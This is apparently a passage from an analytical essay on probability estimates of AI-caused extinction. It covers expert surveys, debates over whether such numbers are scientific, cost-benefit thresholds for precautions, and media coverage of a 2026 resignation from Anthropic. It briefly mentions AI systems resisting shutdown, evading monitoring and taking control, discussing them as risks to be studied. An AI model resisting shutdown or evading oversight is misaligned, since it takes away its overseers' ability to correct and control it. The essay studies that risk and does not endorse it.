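Extinction would also count as a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people, so a consistent forecaster can't think extinction is the more likely of the two. An expert who gives the median answers therefore puts extinction by 2050 at 5 percent at most, even if progress is rapid. Hinton's estimate for extinction, 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, is well above that. His figures on AI taking control can't be compared in this way, because a takeover wouldn't count as a catastrophe here unless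 it killed more than 10 percent of people.

Bengio's 20 percent also covers severe damage to democracy, so it is closer to the panel's forecasts than it looks. The median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### The 2023 survey

The best-known figures for extinction come from an older survey. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

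| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are two or three times the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 80 percent. The mean is

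(0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 80) / 9 ≈ 14.4 percent,

while the median is the fifth answer, 5 percent. (These answers are invented to match the survey's 100-year result.) If the most worried researcher drops from 80 percent to 8, the mean falls to 6.4 percent and the median stays at 5.

The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean makes sense for someone who wants to give every estimate equal weight, including the alarming ones, but quoting it alone can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean, 14.4 percent, as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", just above a list that has Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. A reader would naturally conclude that Hinton's view is average, but more than half of the respondents to that question gave a figure below his range. The label is also too narrow, because the question covered disempowerment as well as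 extinction.

The median was 10 percent when the question asked about losing control of AI and 5 percent when it asked about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have been similar. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit, by contrast, left the median at 5 percent. Either most respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

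Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Human answers had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The agreement among the models is weak evidence because they learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include many articles quoting Hinton.

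### Did worried people answer more often?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's medians are too high.

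Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that many people decided whether to respond based on their views about AI risk. She points out in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for that figure. It is harder to rule out that sceptics stayed away, because 85 percent of those invited never took part.

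Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a similar question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. The audience had chosen to attend and was not a random sample, though changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may also explain some of the difference from the 2023 survey.

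A larger survey appears to contradict Grace's. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in summer 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent. The team reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed equal 4.3 percent of the invitations.

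The 3 percent and the 5 percent measure different things. A researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Grace's respondents seem to have felt similarly, since 86 percent of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan's team also found that 87 percent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

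The two surveys' findings about researchers are mostly consistent, even though the people who ran them disagree about what to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. A median alone does hide that uncertainty, but Grace's team also published the spread of the answers, which is some of the clearest evidence of it.

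Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 38 percent chose faster progress. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure the change. Someone could also want a slowdown because of jobs or cybercrime while thinking extinction very unlikely.

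### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine both kinds of skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects estimated the likelihood of a range of threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

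In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. Few of the participants will be alive in 2100, and the researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe when a wrong forecast is unlikely to embarrass them.

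The superforecasters' track record gives limited support to their AI forecasts, because they earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where past events are often a good guide. The AI experts' pessimism may partly reflect who chooses the field, since people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

The institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12 percent, and once more neither side moved much. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were far closer, with the worried group giving a 40 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the sceptics 30 percent. At least for these sceptics, much of the disagreement was about when the danger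 would arrive.

Small changes in how a question is presented can affect answers more than expertise does. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger's team in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. Grace doubts that her own respondents' 5 percent stands for a tiny probability, because anyone who felt obliged to enter a whole number could have typed 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also didn't give lower figures. These are reasonable arguments for the survey, but they don't establish which format gives the better estimate.

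### Do the unworried know less?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI safety researcher Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 78 percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bengio's argument that almost any goal can lead an AI to avoid shutdown.

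Field's survey can't establish why most researchers are unworried. Intelligibberish, an anonymous blog, concludes that it's because they haven't studied the question, but the cause could run the other way, since researchers who think the danger is silly have less reason to read about it than those who find it plausible. Field's sample is also small, and researchers may know an idea without recognising the jargon for it. LeCun is a counterexample to the blog's explanation, since he has spent years arguing about this idea and remains unconvinced.

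### How typical are the three?

The spread of answers in the 2023 survey roughly shows where each man stands among AI researchers. On the 100-year question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, so the top quarter must begin at 19.9 percent or above. Because people tend to give round numbers, the middle half probably ran from 0.1 to 20 percent.

That would put Bengio's 20 percent at the edge of the most worried quarter, and Hinton's usual 10 to 20 percent between that point and the median. Both are more worried than most of their colleagues, but hardly outliers. Hinton also gave METR a personal estimate of more than 50 percent, which is much rarer. On a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, only about one respondent in ten gave 25 percent or more.

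If LeCun's figure is below 0.01 percent, he would be in the least worried quarter of respondents, some of whom answered 0. The median superforecaster in the tournament, who was sceptical by the standards of this debate, still gave extinction a probability about 40 times as high as 0.01 percent.

LeCun's technical views are much more common than his estimate of the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of 475 members in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In Grace's survey, at least half of the respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent or more. If the two groups are comparable, these views must overlap in at least 26 percent of researchers, who would share LeCun's doubts about today's methods and still put the risk hundreds of times higher than he does.

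None of this makes the typical answer correct. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes O'Donovan's survey as valuable for its insight into how researchers see the risks, not for its "predictive power". Grace's team warns that its respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. In 2023, those respondents expected AI to need 27 years to reach an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, Live Science reported. If researchers can be that wrong about the pace of their own field, their 5 percent for extinction could easily be several times too high or too low.

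## Can a probability for something that has never happened be scientific?

An estimate that may be several times too high or too low does little harm until somebody acts on it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use such estimates to justify restricting what people may do. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them.

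Their example is a ban on releasing open models. A government that imposes one has to justify it to the people it disadvantages. Citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent doesn't do that unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from. They point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They consider three possible sources of evidence for AI extinction (past cases, theory and the forecaster's own judgement) and find all three inadequate.

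### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers the insurer compares them with, which is good enough for selling insurance. Good comparisons are harder to find in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that a Greek exit still belonged to broader groups of events, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

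People have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it, which are the main unknowns.

This seems right, and it is as much a problem for optimists. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions will get a very low probability, since no invention has wiped out humanity, though nobody would be here to record it if one had. They will get a high probability if they instead compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species. The estimate depends on the comparison, and past cases can't show which comparison is right.

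### Theory

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how quickly impacts become rarer with size and extend the pattern to the large ones. They also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Similarly, engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown that has never happened in a new type of reactor by combining the known failure rates of its pumps and valves.

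A probability for something unprecedented can be scientific if people can calculate it from things they have measured. Bengio's formula has the same structure as the reactor calculation, but its inputs are opinions rather than failure rates. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example, in which researchers tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, then making further assumptions about how much the brain uses. Even if those assumptions were sound, they wouldn't help anyone estimate the chance of losing control.

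Researchers could eventually measure some of the missing inputs, such as how often models resist shutdown in tests and how often monitoring software catches them. They would still have to extrapolate from today's models to much more capable ones, without a regular pattern like the one that connects small asteroids to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the forecasts could improve in principle but don't expect that to happen soon.

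### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates very close to zero. The participants' written explanations contained hardly any quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

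People often trust a forecaster with a good record, even one who can't explain a judgement. But Agence Science-Presse's fact-check *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026) concludes that nobody can determine whether one expert's estimate of this risk is more reliable than another's. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why records help so little here. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so the second forecaster's figures are wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent confident that the first would score better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

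Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". The huge numbers come from testing the forecasters mostly on ordinary events. Suppose someone instead asks the second forecaster about a thousand unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The forecaster gives each of them 1 percent, which implies that about ten will happen. Almost certainly none will, and if 1 percent were correct, the chance of none happening would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. Enough questions about rare events would therefore reveal the habit.

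Such a test couldn't show whether someone who is good at forecasting floods and bank failures is also good at forecasting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise this objection, which is the better one.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason is that a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to guess high. In a note they add that, strictly speaking, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the forecaster's range of possible values. As in the earlier example of someone 90 percent sure that LeCun is right, a small chance of a high risk can pull that mean far above the value the forecaster thinks most likely. The mean is still the right figure for a decision, even if it may look inflated, because it allows for the chance of being wrong.

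Narayanan and Kapoor's point about selection bias among forecasters is more convincing, but they don't examine why estimates might be too low. They say that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman works at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and argues that people who state probabilities are easier to hold to account, since others can track who predicts AI progress well. This tracking helps with forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but much less with forecasts of extinction.

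### Does a number claim too much?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same charge more bluntly in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in a podcast interview. The outcome this time was "societal collapse", which differs from both extinction and an AI takeover. Huang replied that the figure wasn't grounded in science or research, and said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

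He is right about that, and Hinton, who calls the figure a wild guess, wouldn't disagree. But Huang had just given a number of his own. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in the interview covered by CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said there was "a 0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world.

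Huang's zero covers only about four years, but it still conflicts with the 10 percent over ten years that Hinton called "not an unreasonable estimate". If the risk is the same each year, Hinton's figure implies about 4 percent over four years. Huang's claim is also bolder, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. He presumably meant only that he finds the idea absurd, but if listeners should read his zero that loosely, they should read Hinton's 10 percent loosely too.

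Huang told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Failed predictions about AI would be a good reason to discount their next one. But their record on extinction is weak evidence, because nobody would survive to see such a prediction come true.

Huang supports precautions. Hong reports that he called concerns about AI safety legitimate, and he told Klein that labs that can't control their models shouldn't ship them. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also backed outside auditors. The auditors will need to know how much risk is too much, so Huang's preferred policy still requires estimating risk. Hinton's reply to Huang was also about precaution. He said his figure was meant to point to a serious risk, Constantin reports.

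In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, responds to Hubinger's claim of more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that nobody has enough of either. Epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger has specialised knowledge of alignment but only graduated from college in 2019.

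The point about evidence applies to Hinton, but the one about short careers doesn't, because he started graduate work in 1972. The evidence point is mainly an objection to how a number sounds, however, and a speaker can partly answer it by explaining where the number came from. Bengio published his formula, and Hinton usually says he is guessing.

Gold would rather people explained how things could go wrong and left out the percentage, but a phrase like "serious risk" can hide a huge disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They think an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. They take this as evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate risk, because experts turn vague fears into figures, which policymakers then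 turn back into vague fears. But if Khan had only said "I'm an optimist", nobody would have noticed how differently she and they understood the word.

Critics can also check a number against their other beliefs, which is hard to do with a claim like "AI is dangerous". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) challenges the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker notes that this is higher than a prediction market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison doesn't refute Alexander, and no market could price extinction properly, since nobody could collect on the bet, but it does prompt readers to consider whether they believe his figure.

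This only works if the number refers to something definite. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes could be similarly bad and objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard. Speakers could answer this objection by defining their terms, but that wouldn't make their estimates better.

### When a rough number is enough

Governments have to decide which precautions to take whether or not they have a good probability. If they reject a precaution because it isn't worth the money, they are assuming that the risk is below some level.

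That level is fairly easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the cost. On average the precaution prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose it costs 0.5 percent of one year's world output, which is more than half a trillion dollars, and removes a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of output. These inputs are only illustrations. The threshold is then

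0.005 / (0.1 × 50) = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should expect the precaution to prevent ten times as much loss as it costs. The ratio rises to 100 at 10 percent and 200 at 20 percent, so the government should pay for the precaution under all three estimates. At 0.01 percent, the figure TechRadar gave as LeCun's upper limit, the expected loss prevented is only a tenth of the cost, and the government should not pay for the precaution.

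For a decision like this one, LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio matters, but the difference between Hinton's 10 percent and Bengio's 20 percent does not.

A rough range won't settle every decision, as the other rows of this table show. They keep the loss at 50 years' output.

| Cost (share of a year's output) | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Estimates that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
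| 0.5% | 10% | 0.1% | 1%, 10%, 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 10%, 20% |
| 75% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

In the last row, Hinton and Bengio would disagree if Hinton used the lower end of his range. But if a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, the gap between 10 and 20 percent matters only when the precaution costs between half a year's and a full year's world output. Few proposals would cost anywhere near that much, though a very long halt to AI development might.

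The probability and the loss also have to refer to the same outcome. Bengio's 20 percent includes severe damage to democracy, which would be a smaller loss than extinction. If the average loss were only five years' output, the first precaution's threshold would rise to 1 percent, still far below his estimate.

The weakest input may be *r*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If so, *r* is negative and no value of *p* can justify the restriction. A higher *p* would only make the restriction more harmful. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could be confident of this when they consider the risk impossible to estimate. Someone can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but this takes an argument, and they leave theirs to a later essay. Hinton and Bengio also need an argument about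 *r*, because a p(doom) contains no information about whether a particular policy would reduce the risk.

Another difficulty in the same discussion is that AI risk has no baseline independent of what people do about it. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth stays the same until somebody tries to deflect it, but companies already work on making their AI systems controllable in order to sell them. In the formula, *p* therefore has to be the risk that remains after everything people would do anyway.

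Someone could also reject the formula. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) writes that he often can't tell whether other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. LeCun plainly thinks it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the second position, at least for governments, since they think a state needs a justification for acting that reasonable people can't simply reject. But a state that ignores the risk also owes a justification to the people who would die in a catastrophe, and "nobody could calculate the odds" isn't obviously better than a justification based on uncertain odds.

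### What if the loss is almost unlimited?

A well-known weakness of the formula is that the threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows, so almost any cost seems justified. Some people consider the loss from extinction millions of times greater than the loss to people alive today, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. If *L* is a million times larger than in the first example, the threshold drops from 0.1 percent to one in a billion. Even the risk implied by LeCun's comparison with an asteroid, about one in a million or less, would then justify the precaution.

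Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the conclusion is the same for every probability above one in a billion, the probability is almost irrelevant. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. Advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, so delaying it carries some tiny risk of extinction too. When *L* is enormous on both sides, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, which nobody can know.

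None of this is much of an objection when *L* is 50 years' output and *p* is 1 percent or more. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and nobody calls that Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that even a 1 percent risk could have drastic implications. With the same *L*, eliminating a 1 percent risk would be worth half a year's world output. They think it would be reckless to make decisions on that scale with so little evidence, and a government would need a better reason than a survey median to spend that much.

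Governments can also afford only a limited number of such precautions. If a hundred speculative dangers passed the test and guarding against each one cost 0.5 percent of world output, the total would be half of everything the world produces. Governments therefore have to rank the dangers, which means comparing their probabilities at least roughly.

### A mathematician tries to decide how worried to be

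The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, has been trying to work out how worried he should be about extinction risk from AI, and says he doesn't really know. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving the same medal this summer, and later asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers agreed, though he isn't an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. With so much at stake, he wants more people to think seriously about the risk.

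Gowers had put off the question partly because he was afraid of the answer. He writes that if he came to believe AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he wasn't sure he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He treats a probability as something he might have to act on, even if nobody can measure it.

Gowers follows the arguments through what he calls layers. The first layer consists of the objections that occur to people straight away, the second of common replies, the third of answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never came out. His main argument at the time was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts this among the first-layer arguments, and Bengio's point about instrumental goals is one reply to it.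 He hopes that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will at least realise they need answers to the replies.

This is a sensible way to proceed without a reference class, because people can check whether an argument survives the obvious reply even when nobody can calculate the odds. But it can mislead. A small group of people who think about little else will have a reply to nearly every objection, whether or not they are right, so being on a higher layer is partly a sign of having spent more time on the subject.

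Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He counts only people alive today, so he avoids the problem of an almost unlimited loss.

The calculation works if Gowers means 0.1 percentage points, such as a reduction from 10 percent to 9.9. But if LeCun is right and the risk is below 0.01 percent, it can't fall by 0.1 points. Eliminating the risk entirely would then save at most about 830,000 lives in expectation, and reducing it by a thousandth would save at most about 830. Gowers can make his case without choosing between 1 percent and 30, but he has to assume that the risk is at least 0.1 percent.

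### Which objections also count against "practically zero"?

Several of these objections are good reasons not to take the difference between 10 and 20 percent seriously. Nobody can make such a fine distinction without a reference class or a theory, and Gold is right that a bare percentage gives the impression that somebody has.

The same lack of evidence is a bigger problem for someone who says the risk is below 0.01 percent, since a figure that low requires near certainty that the pessimists are wrong, and Huang's zero requires complete certainty. Even staying under the 0.1 percent threshold takes more than 99 percent confidence that Hinton's 10 percent is wrong, because 1 percent of 10 percent is 0.1 percent.

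People can assume without consulting a model that Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens won't land next year, because people have been looking at the sky for a long time and have seen no sign of any on the way. But several well-funded companies are openly trying to build AI that is more capable than people. That doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but a sceptic needs a specific reason to think the risk is tiny, such as LeCun's claim that engineers will keep such systems under control.

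Other objections count only against high estimates. If worried people are more likely to study AI safety, that is a reason to lower the field's typical figure. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people, usually those with high estimates. But selection bias would have to be severe to change the decision about the half-trillion-dollar precaution. Even if Hinton's 10 percent were 50 times too high, a 0.2 percent risk would still justify the precaution if it removed a tenth of that risk.

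## What happened when the numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026?

Hinton had been telling radio and television audiences for nearly two years that the risk was 10 to 20 percent, and most people hadn't noticed. In September 2026 a similar figure from a much less famous researcher got tens of millions of views in two days.

### A resignation and a reply

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized"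 what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under that much competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

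Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That post gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one the same night. He agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The British radio station Gaydio reported his view that the risk from present models is low. He worried about AI building smarter versions of itself.

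Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, made much the same point without a number. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

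### How the story spread

Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Three days later, paddo put the count at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement got when he left OpenAI in 2024. The copy of Hubinger's reply that the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* showed 37.2 million views. Coxon's warning, which gave no percentage, therefore got about four times as many views on X as Hubinger's, which did, though replies usually get fewer views than the posts they answer.

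Many headline writers preferred the number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* is typical. Tom's Hardware ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, with a subheading comparing the odds to a football team's chances of reaching the playoffs.

Hubinger's estimate was easier to report accurately than most p(doom)s because he gave both an outcome and a time horizon in one short post, but some writers still got it wrong. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) left out "more than", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon. With a constant annual hazard, 10 percent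 over ten years is only about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk.

The number could also become vaguer on television. In a PBS discussion transcribed by the Minnesota station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told viewers that researchers "assign probabilities to all of these things" and weren't necessarily saying that the worst case was likely, only that it was possible. Even a one-in-a-million risk is possible, so viewers who heard only this would have had little idea how worried Hubinger was.

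### What reporters did with Hinton and LeCun

The table compares five reports on the story. None explains how Hubinger arrived at his figure, and neither does his post.

| Report | Hubinger's estimate | Laureates cited | Caution about the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, first report | More than 10%, extinction, 10 years | None | The warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise" |
| Nolan | More than 10%, extinction, 10 years | None | None |
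| GDN Online, carrying a BBC report | More than 10%, extinction, 10 years | None | Hubinger didn't spell out how it would happen |
| Axios, on the wider debate | More than 10%, extinction, 10 years | Hinton: 10–20%, extinction, no horizon | In a lab, 10% can stand for "enormous uncertainty" |
| Axios, explainer | No figure, only a "non-zero chance" in 10 years | Hinton: 10–20%, no outcome or horizon; LeCun: less likely than a nuclear holocaust | Hinton and LeCun both call such figures wild guesses |

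In its article on the wider debate, Axios cited Hinton to show that Hubinger's position was neither new nor confined to Anthropic. Hinton's figure is good evidence for that, since he gave it long before Hubinger's post and has never worked at the company. It is weaker evidence that 10 percent is about right. Hinton lowered his own estimate from above 50 percent to allow for other people's opinions, so his range isn't an independent estimate. None of the five reports mentions that higher estimate. Hinton gave reporters another number to quote when he answered on *Newsnight* a day after Hubinger's post.

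The explainer reported that Hinton considers such estimates "wild" guesses, but the debate article did not. Neither article gave the 30-year horizon he had stated on Radio 4. The commentator Doyle did, writing that Hinton put the odds of extinction at roughly 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. The horizon matters when the range appears beside Hubinger's figure, which covers only ten years. Unless most of the danger falls in the first decade, Hubinger's estimate was more pessimistic than the range reporters used to support it.

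LeCun's was the only low estimate in Axios's explainer, which also listed Hinton, Amodei, Elon Musk and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the odds of doom at 99.99 percent. A reader might conclude that nearly everyone in AI puts the odds at 10 percent or more. Nolan avoided giving that impression by citing AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had the same medians as the 2023 one. Nolan also called the survey's 10 percent median for losing control of AI close to Hubinger's figure. But unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey question had no ten-year deadline and counted outcomes other than extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming than the typical researcher's.

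Bengio doesn't appear in any of the five. He was giving interviews that month, but he hadn't given a percentage of his own for three years, which may be why he was left out.

### The critics

Marcus responded on 10 September, after Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. He thought Coxon was a credible witness to what people inside the two companies believe, and defended him against false claims about his career. But he doubted that those people know much about the world outside their technical field. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill every person, and said he had never seen anyone from that camp address this problem with sophistication.

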